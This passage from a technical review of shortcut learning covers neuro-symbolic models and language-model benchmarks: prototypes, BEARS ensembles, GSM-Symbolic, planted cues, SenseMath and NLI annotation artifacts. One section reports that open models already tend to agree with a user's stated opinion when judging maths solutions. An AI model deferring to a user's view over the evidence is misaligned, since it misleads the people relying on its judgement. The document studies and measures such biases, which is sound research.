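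One labelled image per concept excludes as many shortcuts as labelling every occurrence of those concepts, according to the paper's counting argument. If all concepts have a labelled image, only the intended map remains. The argument relies on the two assumptions behind the earlier counts. It also requires that all images of a concept lie closest to the same prototype and that different concepts have different prototypes.

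The argument depends heavily on this last assumption because it rules out mergers before any labels are used. On MNAdd-EvenOdd, it would leave only two readings, and a single labelled digit could decide between them. Training may not produce groups this well separated, so the method still needs testing.

The experiments used one labelled image for each of the ten digits in MNAdd-EvenOdd, nine labelled images for Kand-Logic, and 126 dashcam images from BDD-OIA, each with 21 yes/no labels. For comparison, the researchers trained ordinary networks on the same labelled images, then on the task. For MNAdd-EvenOdd and Kand-Logic, this pretraining also used more than 150 altered copies of the images. The table gives concept F1.

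| Task and method | No concept labels | Pretraining on the labelled images | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNAdd-EvenOdd, DeepProbLog | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| MNAdd-EvenOdd, Semantic Loss | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.98 |
| MNAdd-EvenOdd, Logic Tensor Networks | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Kand-Logic, Semantic Loss | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Kand-Logic, Logic Tensor Networks | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
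| BDD-OIA, DeepProbLog | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

Prototypes made a large difference on handwritten digits, which vary a lot. On Kand-Logic, where red circles all look similar, nearly all of the gain came from the labels, and pretraining on those labels worked almost as well as using prototypes.

The BDD-OIA result is weak. Concept F1 rose from 0.08 to 0.16, but the standard deviations were 0.13 and 0.15, so the difference could be chance. The drop in concept collapse from 0.82 to 0.35 is clearer, but it shows only that the model used more combinations of concepts, which may not be the right ones. The baseline of 0.08 is also far below the 0.39 that Marconato and colleagues reported for DeepProbLog in 2023, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

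If a concept has no labelled image, the method places its prototype at random around the average of the known prototypes, so performance depends on how widely it scatters them. This is probably one reason scores on Kand-Logic fell so sharply when one or two values had no examples, as described earlier.

### Making a model uncertain where several maps fit

When removing a shortcut is impractical, a model can at least give low confidence to the concepts the shortcut affects. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* does this by training several networks and averaging their concept predictions. One term in the loss rewards the networks for learning different maps from inputs to concepts, and another spreads their predictions over more concepts. According to the 2026 overview, five to ten networks are enough.

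MNAdd-Half shows how this works. Its sums allow three readings of the digits 0 to 4. Suppose BEARS trains three networks and each learns a different one:

| Image | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Certain |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Certain |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | One third each |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | One third each |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | One third each |

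All three networks give 5 for the training pair 2+3, so averaging doesn't hurt accuracy there. For the held-out pair 2+2 they give 4, 6 and 8, and the ensemble assigns each answer a probability of one third. A single network would put almost all its probability on one answer, which is wrong for two of the three readings.

BEARS shows where a concept label would help most, but it doesn't remove the shortcut. In this example, labelling one image of a 2 as "2" would also identify the intended reading of 3 and 4. The overview reports that choosing labels this way outperforms choosing them by a standard model's own uncertainty. BEARS can still miss a shortcut if all the networks learn the same one.

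A single network usually can't express this kind of uncertainty, because most neuro-symbolic models assume that concepts are independent once the image is known. They compute the probability of a pair of digits by multiplying the probabilities of the two digits. In the example, the ensemble divides its probability for an image of 2 and 3 among (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 1), which all add up to 5. A network with independent digits and the same average predictions for each digit would spread its probability equally over nine pairs, including (2, 2) and (4, 3). Only three of the nine add up to 5, so the network would give the correct sum a probability of one third.

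Training penalises that network and pushes it to commit to one pair of digits. A network that predicts the two digits independently can be certain of their sum only if it is certain of both digits. If the first digit could be 2 or 3, each possible second digit would give two different sums.

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, proved that common loss functions push networks with independent concepts towards overconfidence. Some researchers doubted that the assumption limits models in practice. In response, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, proved that such models can never represent uncertainty over certain combinations of concepts. They therefore can't signal that they have taken a shortcut. BEARS avoids the problem because an average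 of several independent models is generally not independent itself.

A 2026 method called NeSyDM needs only one model. It starts with all concepts hidden and reveals them in several steps, so later predictions can depend on earlier ones. According to the overview, NeSyDM matches or beats BEARS both at confidence calibration and at predicting concepts in out-of-distribution tests. Emile van Krieken helped develop NeSyDM and co-wrote the overview, so this is not an independent assessment.

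Smoothing requires fewer resources and limits how certain a model can be about any concept. This prevents the model from relying entirely on one wrong map, but the model can still mix several wrong maps and predict the right label.

### A 2026 method and the lack of a fair comparison

*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) describes MatLP, a method that writes the rules as a matrix and trains the network to reduce violations of them. Takemura and Inoue tested MatLP on MNAdd-Half and then added training sums to remove the ambiguity. They compared it with other systems, including NeurASP, which uses a logic solver during training. The table gives the percentage of digits read correctly.

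| Training sums | MatLP | NeurASP, digit pairs listed | NeurASP, ordinary addition | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original four | 41.1 | 41.1 | 41.0 | 0.2 |
| Plus 0+2 | 68.3 | 97.4 | 41.1 | 0.2 |
| Plus 0+2 and 0+3 | 80.1 | 91.7 | 91.5 | 0.2 |
| Plus 0+2 and 0+4 | 81.8 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 0.2 |
| Plus all three | 99.5 | 99.3 | 99.5 | 0.2 |

The first row is what a shortcut would produce. In the MNIST test set, 2,115 of the 5,139 images of digits from 0 to 4 (41.2%) show a 0 or a 1, so a model that reads only those two digits correctly would score about 41%.

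Adding 0+2=2 is enough to exclude every wrong reading, although Takemura and Inoue expected each added sum to exclude more. It fixes the reading of 2, and the original sums then fix 3 and 4. MatLP's 68.3% in the second row therefore reflects a problem with training, not a remaining shortcut.

DeepProbLog's 0.2% score probably comes from an error in the experiment. A model that gave the same answer for every image would score at least 19%, and DeepProbLog read about 40% of the digits correctly in the BEARS experiments. This undermines the paper's conclusion that DeepProbLog can't escape its shortcuts.

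The models may also have had different information. As printed, MatLP's rule for the sum 5 requires the first image to be a 2 and the second a 3, which reveals the digits, whereas ordinary addition would also allow 3+2 or 4+1. But under the printed rule, no shortcut would fit even in the first row, so the experiment may have used a different rule.

The paper has better evidence on a different problem, in which a model satisfies a rule by never meeting its condition. The researchers removed all labels for the digit 6 and gave the models the rule "if the image looks like a 9 when rotated, it is a 6". A model can obey this rule by never reading a rotated image as a 9. DeepProbLog, NeurASP and the Semantic Loss recognised none of the 6s, while MatLP recognised 92.3% and DeepStochLog, an older system, recognised 97.7%. When the researchers removed the labels for 9 instead, MatLP recognised 65.6%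 and DeepStochLog 96.2%.

No independent comparison of remedies appears to have used equal amounts of concept supervision. In the 2025 comparison on MNAdd-EvenOdd, prototypes used ten labelled images, while the standard concept-label remedy used a label for every 4 and 9 in the training data. These labels covered only two of the ten digits and numbered about 3,360, if all 16 training pairs were equally common. With entropy added, this remedy scored 0.96 for DeepProbLog and 0.98 for Logic Tensor Networks, about the same as prototypes, but only 0.31 for the Semantic Loss.

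The comparison between prototypes and pretraining is fairer because both used the same labelled images, but the prototype method's inventors ran the comparison. A better test would give every remedy the same labelled images, tune them all on a small, separate set with concept labels, and include the cost of that set in each remedy's total.

### Remedies for rules that stay ambiguous with full data

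More training examples can't help when the rules are ambiguous even with exhaustive data. The parity of two bits is a small enough task that we can count the maps each remedy leaves. The table assumes that training includes all four strings and that each remedy fully achieves its aim. A count of one means that only the intended map remains.

| Added remedy | Network reads both bits together | Same network reads each bit separately | Cost |
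|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 2 | None |
| Reconstruction | 4 | 2 | A decoder, and sometimes lower label accuracy |
| Entropy | 4 | 2 | Little computation, and sometimes lower label accuracy |
| Second label: are both bits 1? | 4 | 1 | One more label per training image |
| Concept labels for the string 01 | 8 | 1 | Two concept labels |
| Concept labels for all four strings | 1 | 1 | Eight concept labels |

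Reconstruction and entropy can't remove the shortcut that flips both bits, because that shortcut keeps the two values distinct and uses them equally often. For the same reason, they can't exclude any of the 72 maps that fit Kand-Logic. Separate processing doesn't solve Kand-Logic either, because each object has both a colour and a shape.

Concept labels and a well-chosen second task are effective at preventing shortcuts. They need much less labelled data when the same network processes every object, because what it learns from one labelled object applies to the others. The greedy repair procedure in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* can be used to choose which concepts to label. Prototypes can further reduce the number of labelled images needed if images of the same concept look alike.

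Wrong concept labels can also reduce label accuracy, as probably happened on the dashcam images. BEARS needs no concept labels, but it does not make the rules less ambiguous, and it requires training five to ten networks instead of one.

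## Text tests with planted or varied cues for language models

Most of the tests in the earlier sections compare the concepts a model outputs with the true ones. A language model usually returns only text, and any reasoning it writes out may not be what produced the answer. Designers therefore write two versions of each question that differ only in a cue, and check whether the answer changes. Like the driving questions, most of these tests are meant to detect input shortcuts.

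### Measuring the effect of a cue

Suppose a test has 100 four-option multiple-choice questions. Each question has a plain version and a cued version, which adds a remark recommending one of the wrong options. The table shows how an invented model does on the 100 pairs.

| | Right with the remark | Wrong with the remark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Wrong without it | 2 | 18 | 20 |
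| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

The accuracy gap is the accuracy on one version minus the accuracy on the other, here 80 − 62 = 18 percentage points. The cue-choice rate is the share of cued questions on which the model picks the answer that the cue suggests. The model would sometimes pick those answers without the cue, so this rate should be compared with a baseline. If the model picks them on 24% of the cued questions and 6% of the plain ones, the remark raised the rate by 18 points, which accounts for the whole gap.

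Another model could have the same two accuracies but pick the recommended option on only 12 of the cued questions. That is about a third of its 38 errors, as we would expect if the errors were spread evenly across the three wrong options. The remark lowered this model's accuracy without steering it toward the recommended option, as any extra sentence might.

Pairing also makes the result easier to trust. The remark changed whether the answer was right in 22 pairs, and in 20 of those the answer went from right to wrong. If the remark had no effect, a split this lopsided would occur about once in 8,000 tests. But many language models choose their words partly at random, so the designer should also run the plain version twice to see how often answers change when the text stays the same.

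A remark that recommends the right option is also useful, because a model that follows remarks will score much higher with the remark than without it.

### Changing how logic problems are sampled

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, generated problems with a program and varied how it sampled them, instead of editing problems one at a time. In their test, SimpleLogic, a model gets facts and rules about a person and must decide whether a statement follows. For example, if Alice is kind and busy, anyone kind and busy is tired, and anyone tired is late, then "Alice is late" follows in two steps. Each problem uses 5 to 30 adjectives, has at most four rules per adjective, and needs up to six steps. The sentences follow a fixed pattern and the adjectives' meanings don't affect the answer, so a model can't get help from wording or general knowledge.

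The researchers trained BERT after first showing that it had enough capacity for the task. They set the weights of a 12-layer BERT by hand so that each layer carried out one step of the proof, and this version solved every problem of up to ten steps. Lack of capacity therefore can't explain any failure by a trained BERT.

They drew the training problems in two ways. The "rules first" method picks facts and rules at random and then works out which statements follow. The "labels first" method decides which statements are true and then picks facts and rules that fit. Either method can produce every possible problem, though not equally often. Each dataset had 560,000 problems. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent by the number of steps a problem needs.

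| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Labels first | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Labels first | Labels first | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Labels first | Rules first | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
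| Both | Labels first, with more alternative proofs | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

The logic is the same in every row, so a model that had learned to reason should do equally well in all of them. Training on both kinds of problem helped, but the failure returned after a small change to the sampling.

BERT could use the number of rules as a cue. Adding a rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, so problems with many rules more often have the answer "true". In the rules-first data, 49.9% of problems with 38 rules were true, compared with 92.7% of those with 80. Zhang, Li and colleagues built a balanced version in which the number of rules no longer predicts the answer for problems with up to 80 rules, then compared BERT's accuracy on six-step problems.

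| Trained on | Rules first | Rules first, balanced | Labels first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | 95.5 | 88.3 | 57.3 |
| Rules first, balanced | 97.0 | 94.4 | 68.1 |

They argue that only reliance on the number of rules can explain the first model's drop from 95.5 to 88.3. This claim seems too strong, because balancing mostly removes true statements from problems with many rules, and the remaining statements may be harder. Showing that 80 rules never lead to a conclusion, for example, means checking all of them. The improvement from 57.3 to 68.1 is better evidence, since the labels-first test stayed the same. But even after balanced training, accuracy was 29 points lower on labels-first problems than on ordinary rules-first ones, so this one cue leaves much unexplained.

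The number of problems a designer has to generate grows quickly as they remove more cues at once. Of the rules-first problems with 15 facts, 90.8% were true. Among those that also had 58 rules and a certain average rule length, 99.1% were true. To balance true and false problems in that group without shrinking it, the designer would have to generate about 56 times as many problems as they keep.

A paired test would isolate the effect of the number of rules more cleanly. The designer could take a problem and add 40 rules whose conditions are never met, which leaves the correct answer unchanged. The extra text might confuse the model in general, so the evidence that it relies on the number of rules would be many more switches from "false" to "true" than from "true" to "false".

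These accuracies are weak evidence of how current language models would perform, because those models can write out a proof step by step, whereas BERT has to answer in a single pass through its layers. But the link between the number of rules and the answer is a property of the problems, so it is present whichever model is tested.

### Changing names, numbers and clauses in arithmetic problems

GSM8K is a widely used public collection of school-level word problems, so a model may have seen its questions during training. To get around this, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues created *GSM-Symbolic* (preprint 2024, peer-reviewed version 2025), which turns questions into templates in which the names and numbers can change while the solution method stays the same. They made 50 sets of 100 questions from these templates. All the models they tested, which date from 2024 or earlier, lost accuracy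 when only the numbers changed.

An obvious objection is that the gap could be sampling noise. A model with a 90% chance of getting each question right will average 90 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 3, so scores of 86 and 94 on two sets would not be unusual. The original questions are one such set. Averaging over 50 sets makes the new score precise but doesn't reduce the noise in the original score, which could easily produce a three-point gap.

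A revised version of the preprint replies to Ivanova and colleagues (2025), who had questioned its statistics, and reports a t-test on the 50 question sets. A t-test measures how large a difference in averages is relative to the spread of the scores. If it treats the original score as fixed, it still doesn't account for chance variation in that score. It also can't show why accuracy fell. The new questions may contain larger numbers, and a model can choose the right method but make a mistake in a long multiplication, which wouldn't be a sign that it had memorised the original.

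*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) sets out to separate these explanations. It uses generalised linear mixed models, a kind of regression that can allow for some questions being harder than others, and proceeds as follows:

1. It repeats the GSM-Symbolic experiments and tests, for each language model, whether changing the questions has a significant effect.
2. It gives the models that show an effect the same questions in four other prompt formats, two in ordinary language and two in code, to see whether the effect disappears.
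3. It adds the presence of large numbers to the regression and tests whether any effect of the changed questions remains.

If the effect disappears under another prompt, the original drop came at least partly from how the researchers asked the question. If it disappears once the regression controls for large numbers, harder arithmetic is the likelier cause. With a significance threshold of 5%, about one model in 20 will show an effect by chance, and an effect that is no longer significant may still exist if there are too few data to detect it. Reporting the size of each effect and its margin of error would be more informative than counting significant models.

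GSM-NoOp, introduced in the same preprint, adds a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. Suppose Mia picks 40 apples on Friday and 30 on Saturday, and five of Saturday's apples are smaller than average. The correct total is 70, but a model that subtracts the small apples answers 65. The designer can work out this wrong answer in advance and count how often models give it, which provides a cue-choice rate even without answer options. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that such clauses cut accuracy by up to 65%.

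The drop is too large to be noise, but ambiguous wording might explain it. If five of the apples are rotten instead of small, a sensible person might leave them out. Critics who reran the test on later models, without the clauses that could affect the calculation, report a much smaller drop. If they are right, much of the original drop came from models reading badly worded questions in a reasonable way.

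Their objection doesn't apply to clauses that are clearly irrelevant. Solving a school problem usually requires every number in it, so a model can do well by finding a use for each one. Subtracting the small apples would then be a true input shortcut. To distinguish this from a reasonable reading, a designer could ask people to solve the altered questions and keep only those on which nearly everyone ignores the clause. Another version could instead add a sentence of the same length without a number. If accuracy drops as much with that sentence, the number isn't causing the drop.

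### Planting cues in training and in prompts

When a test varies names and numbers, the designer has to guess which cues a model picked up during training. Planting a cue avoids this. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) planted one in *Do Latent Tokens Think?* to examine continuous chain of thought, in which a model feeds its internal activations back in as the next step instead of writing its intermediate steps in words, so nobody can read them.

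The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 3 8B Instruct on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, after arranging the options so that C was correct about 75% of the time. In the test set, all four options were correct equally often. Accuracy was only slightly lower than after training on balanced options. But when the model was wrong, it chose C about 70% of the time, compared with about 30% after balanced training and the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the options.

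Accuracy hides this preference because the model gains on questions where C is right and loses on the others. Suppose both models get 60 of 100 questions right. The model trained on skewed options picks C in about 28 of its 40 errors, and the other picks C in about 12 of its 40. The first model probably falls back on C mostly when it doesn't know the answer, since choosing C every time would give it only 25% accuracy.

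Zhang, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o write long passages for HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts. Each passage related to the answer without stating it. They trained one model on questions with these passages and another on questions without them. They then tested both models on questions alone, questions with a passage about the right answer, and questions with a passage about a wrong answer.

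| Trained with passages? | Passage about the right answer | No passage | Passage about a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Slightly over 60% | Slightly over 60% | Slightly over 60% |
| Yes | Nearly 100% | 13% | Nearly 0% |

The accuracy gap between helpful and misleading passages is close to 100 points for the second model and about zero for the first. In nearly all its errors in the last column, the second model gave the answer the passage suggested.

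It is less clear that continuous thoughts caused the reliance on the shortcut. The share of errors that followed the passage was 20% after the first round of training, which used only written steps, and nearly 100% from the second round onward, when continuous steps were introduced. Zhang, Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that continuous steps encourage shortcuts. But by the second round the model had also seen twice as much data containing the cue. Training a model for as long on the same data with written steps would settle the question, but they report no such comparison. They acknowledge that their explanation of why the method relies on shortcuts is largely speculative.

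In a more informative experiment, they inserted the intermediate steps that the model had produced for one question into another question. With written steps, LLaMA 3 8B's accuracy on MMLU fell from 62.8% to 43.4%. With continuous steps, it went from 60.9% to 61.0%, so those steps carried almost nothing the model needed to answer the question.

In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) planted a user's opinion as a cue. Their models had to judge whether a solution to a maths problem was correct. Each input ended with a statement that the user thought the solution was correct, thought it was incorrect, or was unsure. During fine-tuning, one of these statements accompanied 95% of the incorrect solutions and 5% of the correct ones. The test reversed these shares.

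The study tested six open models from the Gemma 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 families and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random correct solution above a random incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. After fine-tuning, the models averaged 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the training method. This is close to the 0.05 that a model would score if it used only the user's statement, so the statement nearly always outweighed the solution. Models fine-tuned on balanced data scored 0.69 and 0.79.

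Even without fine-tuning, the same models scored 0.11 on this test. They already tended to agree with the user, so the designer didn't need to plant a shortcut. The effect depends on the cue. When the models had to tell attorneys from paralegals in short biographies, with the person's gender as the cue, they scored 0.76 without fine-tuning and 0.27 to 0.38 after training on skewed data.

Matton and colleagues also measure how much a cue shifts a model's confidence, which can reveal an effect even when no answer changes. If the model gives "correct" a probability of p, the log-odds are log(p / (1 − p)). The shift is the difference in log-odds between two versions of the same item, averaged over all items. For instance, if the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6 when the user's opinion changes, the model still answers "correct", but the log-odds have fallen by 1.8.

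In training, the designated statement is 19 times as common with incorrect solutions as with correct ones, and the reverse holds for the other two statements. A model that has learned these frequencies perfectly would lower its log-odds that a solution is correct by log 19, or 2.9, for the designated statement and raise them by 2.9 for the others. If the solution alone justifies a probability of 0.90, the model would give it 0.32 with the designated statement and over 0.99 with either of the others. On the training data, this is the best possible use of the evidence, and it is a shortcut only because the designer wanted the model to judge the solution.

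Paired versions can also reduce the problem. Matton and colleagues put each of the three statements after each solution in turn and averaged the model's answers. This raised AUROC from 0.11 to 0.61 without fine-tuning, and from below 0.08 to about 0.7 with it. The method requires someone to know the cue in advance and edit it without changing anything else. That is easy for a sentence at the end of a prompt but harder for gender in a biography, where they used another language model to make the edits.

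### Quick methods that are legitimate

Some researchers use "shortcut" to mean a valid and efficient solution, such as calculating 98 × 34 as 100 × 34 − 2 × 34 = 3,332 instead of multiplying digit by digit. Because this method is mathematically correct, it will also work on any new test. We call it a "quick method" to avoid confusing it with the shortcuts in the rest of this report.

*SenseMath* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models use quick methods and can identify when those methods apply. It covers eight types of method, such as rounding to a nearby power of ten or comparing fractions by their distance from 1. Each type has 50 templates, and each template appears with numbers of 2, 4, 8 and 16 digits, in three versions at each length. The test has 4,800 items in total. A quick method works well in the strong version, helps a little in the weak one and doesn't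 work in the control.

Each model answers under three prompts. In one, it is told to reason step by step. In the "number sense" prompt, it is told to use easy calculations, intuition and estimation, with brief reasoning. In the strict prompt, it is told to do every computation digit by digit, without estimation or shortcuts. The usage rate is the share of answers that use a quick method on items where one is available, as judged by GPT-4.1-mini.

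On strong items with four digits, the five models used quick methods in 20 to 39% of answers under the step-by-step prompt, 68 to 86% under the number-sense prompt, and at most 9% under the strict one. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that the models can use quick methods but often don't unless told to. The rates may exaggerate the difference, because the number-sense prompt asks for brief reasoning and the judge's instructions treat skipped calculation steps as a sign of a quick method. An ordinary calculation with some steps left out could therefore be counted as a quick method.

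If quick methods are what helps, the number-sense prompt should raise accuracy more on strong items than on controls. It did for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-30B, which gained 5 to 9 points on strong items and 3 to 5 on controls. GPT-4.1-mini gained 9 points on both. Zhuang and colleagues interpret this as a genuine improvement in its reasoning, but quick methods can't explain the gain on controls, which don't allow them. The experiment capped every answer at 512 tokens (word pieces), and a long multiplication written out in full may reach that limit before it produces an answer. A prompt that asks for brief reasoning would avoid this, which would also explain why GPT-4.1-mini gained 15 points on strong items with eight digits but only one point on those with two. Repeating the experiment with a higher limit would be an easy way to check this explanation.

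Zhuang and colleagues tested whether models know when a quick method applies by asking them whether mental arithmetic or a clever observation would solve a problem significantly faster than computing it step by step. GPT-4o-mini answered yes every time, so it got all the strong items right and all the controls wrong, for 66% overall. The other four models scored between 61% and 65%, and the best of them rejected only 21% of the controls.

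However, "yes" is a defensible answer for some of the controls. One published example, 47 × 40, has no number near 100, but it can be solved quickly by multiplying 47 by 4 and adding a zero. Another is 33 × 87 with the options 3,031, 2,973, 3,187 and 2,871. According to the paper, a solver can't eliminate any of them. Yet the answer must end in 1, because 3 × 7 = 21, and it must be less than 33 × 90 = 2,970, which leaves only 2,871. These controls block one particular method, but the models were asked about any method. The models do tend to say yes, but finding out how many of those answers were wrong would require checking each control for other quick methods.

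That last example also shows how a quick method can become a shortcut. Eliminating options by their last digit is good number sense, but in a test meant to measure multiplication it would be an input shortcut, because it gets the right answer without multiplying. The designer of such a test should choose wrong options that end in the same digit as the right answer.

In *Break the Chain*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024) collected 449 reasoning questions that each have a quick solution and a detailed one. Their dataset, ShortcutQA, contains 156 analytical, 108 logical and 185 mathematical questions from reasoning tests and Chinese university entrance exams. On the mathematical questions, a prompt that encouraged innovative shortcuts raised accuracy from 25.00% to 32.14%.

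This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The percentages fit 84 questions, not 185, with 21 right answers before and 27 after. A gain of six could easily be chance, and if the questions have four options, the starting score is no better than guessing. ShortcutQA also has no matched controls, so a higher score can't show whether the model used the intended quick solution. SenseMath is more recent and much larger, and it has matched controls.

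### What difficulty settings can and can't show

Programs that write reasoning problems usually let the designer choose how hard they are, but a steep fall in accuracy as difficulty rises doesn't prove that a model had been relying on a shortcut. FRONTIER-4.5K, a set of 4,500 generated problems from *SPARK* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), shows why. It has three parts of 1,500 problems each, and every problem has a difficulty between 0 and 1. The table shows what determines the difficulty and how two small open models score, in percent.

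| Part | What makes a problem harder | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | More transformations in a row, more interacting variables | 55.5 | 88.8 |
| Logical | Longer chains of rules, more irrelevant facts | 48.2 | 76.4 |
| Algorithmic | Larger and denser networks of points, harder questions about them | 12.5 | 20.1 |

A model that reasons correctly can still slip occasionally. If it gets each step right 98% of the time and needs every step, it will solve 90% of five-step problems, 67% of 20-step problems and 45% of 40-step problems, even without using a shortcut.

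Text length is also a confound, because the harder algorithmic problems involve larger networks, which take more text to describe. Zhang, Sun and colleagues found that length distorted their measurements of how strongly a model's internal activations respond to small disturbances. The response weakened on harder problems largely because the text was longer, so they compared each problem with others of similar length. A test designer can also control for length when measuring accuracy, for instance by padding easy problems with irrelevant facts until they are as long as the hard ones.

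A model that relies on a shortcut can score higher on problems that take more steps. The BERT model trained on labels-first problems scored 53% on two-step rules-first problems and 69% on six-step ones, although it hadn't learned the logic. A cue can also get stronger as problems get harder. If the task is to decide whether two points in a network are connected, the answer is nearly always yes when the network is random and dense, so a model can do well without tracing a path.

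To detect a shortcut, the designer has to vary the cue separately at each level of difficulty. In the invented example below, the cue points to the right answer in half the problems and to a wrong one in the other half.

| | Easy: cue right / cue wrong | Easy: average | Hard: cue right / cue wrong | Hard: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that ignores the cue | 95% / 95% | 95% | 60% / 60% | 60% |
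| Model that uses the cue when unsure | 99% / 91% | 95% | 95% / 25% | 60% |

The two models have the same average accuracy at both difficulty levels, so plotting accuracy against difficulty would give identical curves. The accuracy gap is zero for the first model at both levels, but for the second it grows from 8 points on easy problems to 70 on hard ones.

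## Finding and removing shortcuts that nobody planted

Most benchmarks contain cues that nobody planted, so an auditor doesn't know in advance where to look for their effects. The usual first step is to test a blind baseline, a model that isn't given the information the task is supposed to require. If it still beats chance, the input it does receive must contain cues to some of the answers. The driving tests with black images used this method, which was already common in tests of language understanding.

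### Answering from half of the question

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true (entailment), possibly true (neutral) or definitely false (contradiction). To build two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

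Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only which words and word pairs occurred in them. It labelled 67% of the SNLI test set correctly and 52 to 54% of MultiNLI, compared with 34 to 35% for always choosing the most common label.

The crowd workers' habits explain this. They often added "not" or "nobody" to contradict a premise. For a neutral hypothesis, they added a reason or purpose that the premise didn't mention, and for entailment they replaced specific words with general ones such as "animal". The SNLI instructions may have encouraged these habits. For an example premise about two dogs running through a field, the sample hypotheses included animals being outdoors and puppies running "to catch a stick".

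Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test questions into easy ones, which the blind classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full models from 2016 to 2018 scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI questions and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers conclude that such models rely heavily on the cues. The 21-point difference suggests that the cues helped, although the hard questions may also be harder for other reasons. But the best model must have used the premise for many of the hard questions, because a model that used the same cues in the same way as the blind classifier would score zero on them.

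SNLI hasn't changed, so it still contains the cues. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the main words by which a hypothesis-only model recognises contradictions. Having language models write the hypotheses doesn't solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers are also highly accurate on these hypotheses. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, so the models' hypotheses may share cues that SNLI lacks.

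### Training on the test set

Testing an existing model without images shows which questions it can already answer blind. It doesn't show which ones the model could answer after learning the test's patterns. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, therefore propose that designers train a blind model on the test itself before they release it. For tests with pictures or videos, the audit works as follows:

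1. The designer splits the questions at random into five parts.
2. A language model, Qwen2-7B, trains on four of the parts. It receives the questions, the answer options and the correct answers, but no images.
3. The model answers the fifth part. A multiple-choice question's bias score, s(x), is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. For questions with a numerical answer, the score gives partial credit for close estimates.
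4. The designer repeats steps 2 and 3 until every part has been the held-out one.
5. The average of all the bias scores, minus the same model's average before training, shows how much the model learned from patterns in the test.
6. The designer removes or rewrites the questions with the highest scores, or decides to accept them, and then runs the audit again.

For example, CV-Bench asks which of two objects in a picture is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, so always answering "books" is right 94% of the time. Suppose the blind model learns this frequency and gives "books" a probability of 0.94 in each of these questions. The 60 questions where books are closer then get a bias score of 0.94 and the other four get 0.06, for an average of 0.88. A model that had not learned the pattern would average 0.50.

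The designer should replace 28 of the 60 flagged questions with ones whose pictures show the books farther away. This gives 32 questions of each kind and keeps the test at its original size. Deleting all 60 would leave four questions in which the books are never closer, so "not the books" would be right every time. Deleting 56 would balance the answers but leave only eight questions. Gururangan and colleagues similarly warned in 2018 that if a designer deletes every contradiction containing "no", the word becomes a sign of the other two labels. They suggested balancing cues across labels instead.

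The table gives the blind model's scores in percent. It also shows how often GPT-4o, a model from 2024, chose the right option without images. GPT-4o's column uses a different scoring rule, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

| Benchmark | Blind Qwen2-7B, before training | After training | Gain (from unrounded scores) | GPT-4o, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench: distances, sizes and directions in videos of rooms | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 | 34.0 (multiple choice only) |
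| CV-Bench: counting, position and depth in pictures | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 | 44.8 |
| VideoMME: general questions about videos | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMMU: exam questions with images | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |
| MMStar: questions selected to require the image | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 | Not reported |

### Patterns in the test and knowledge of the world

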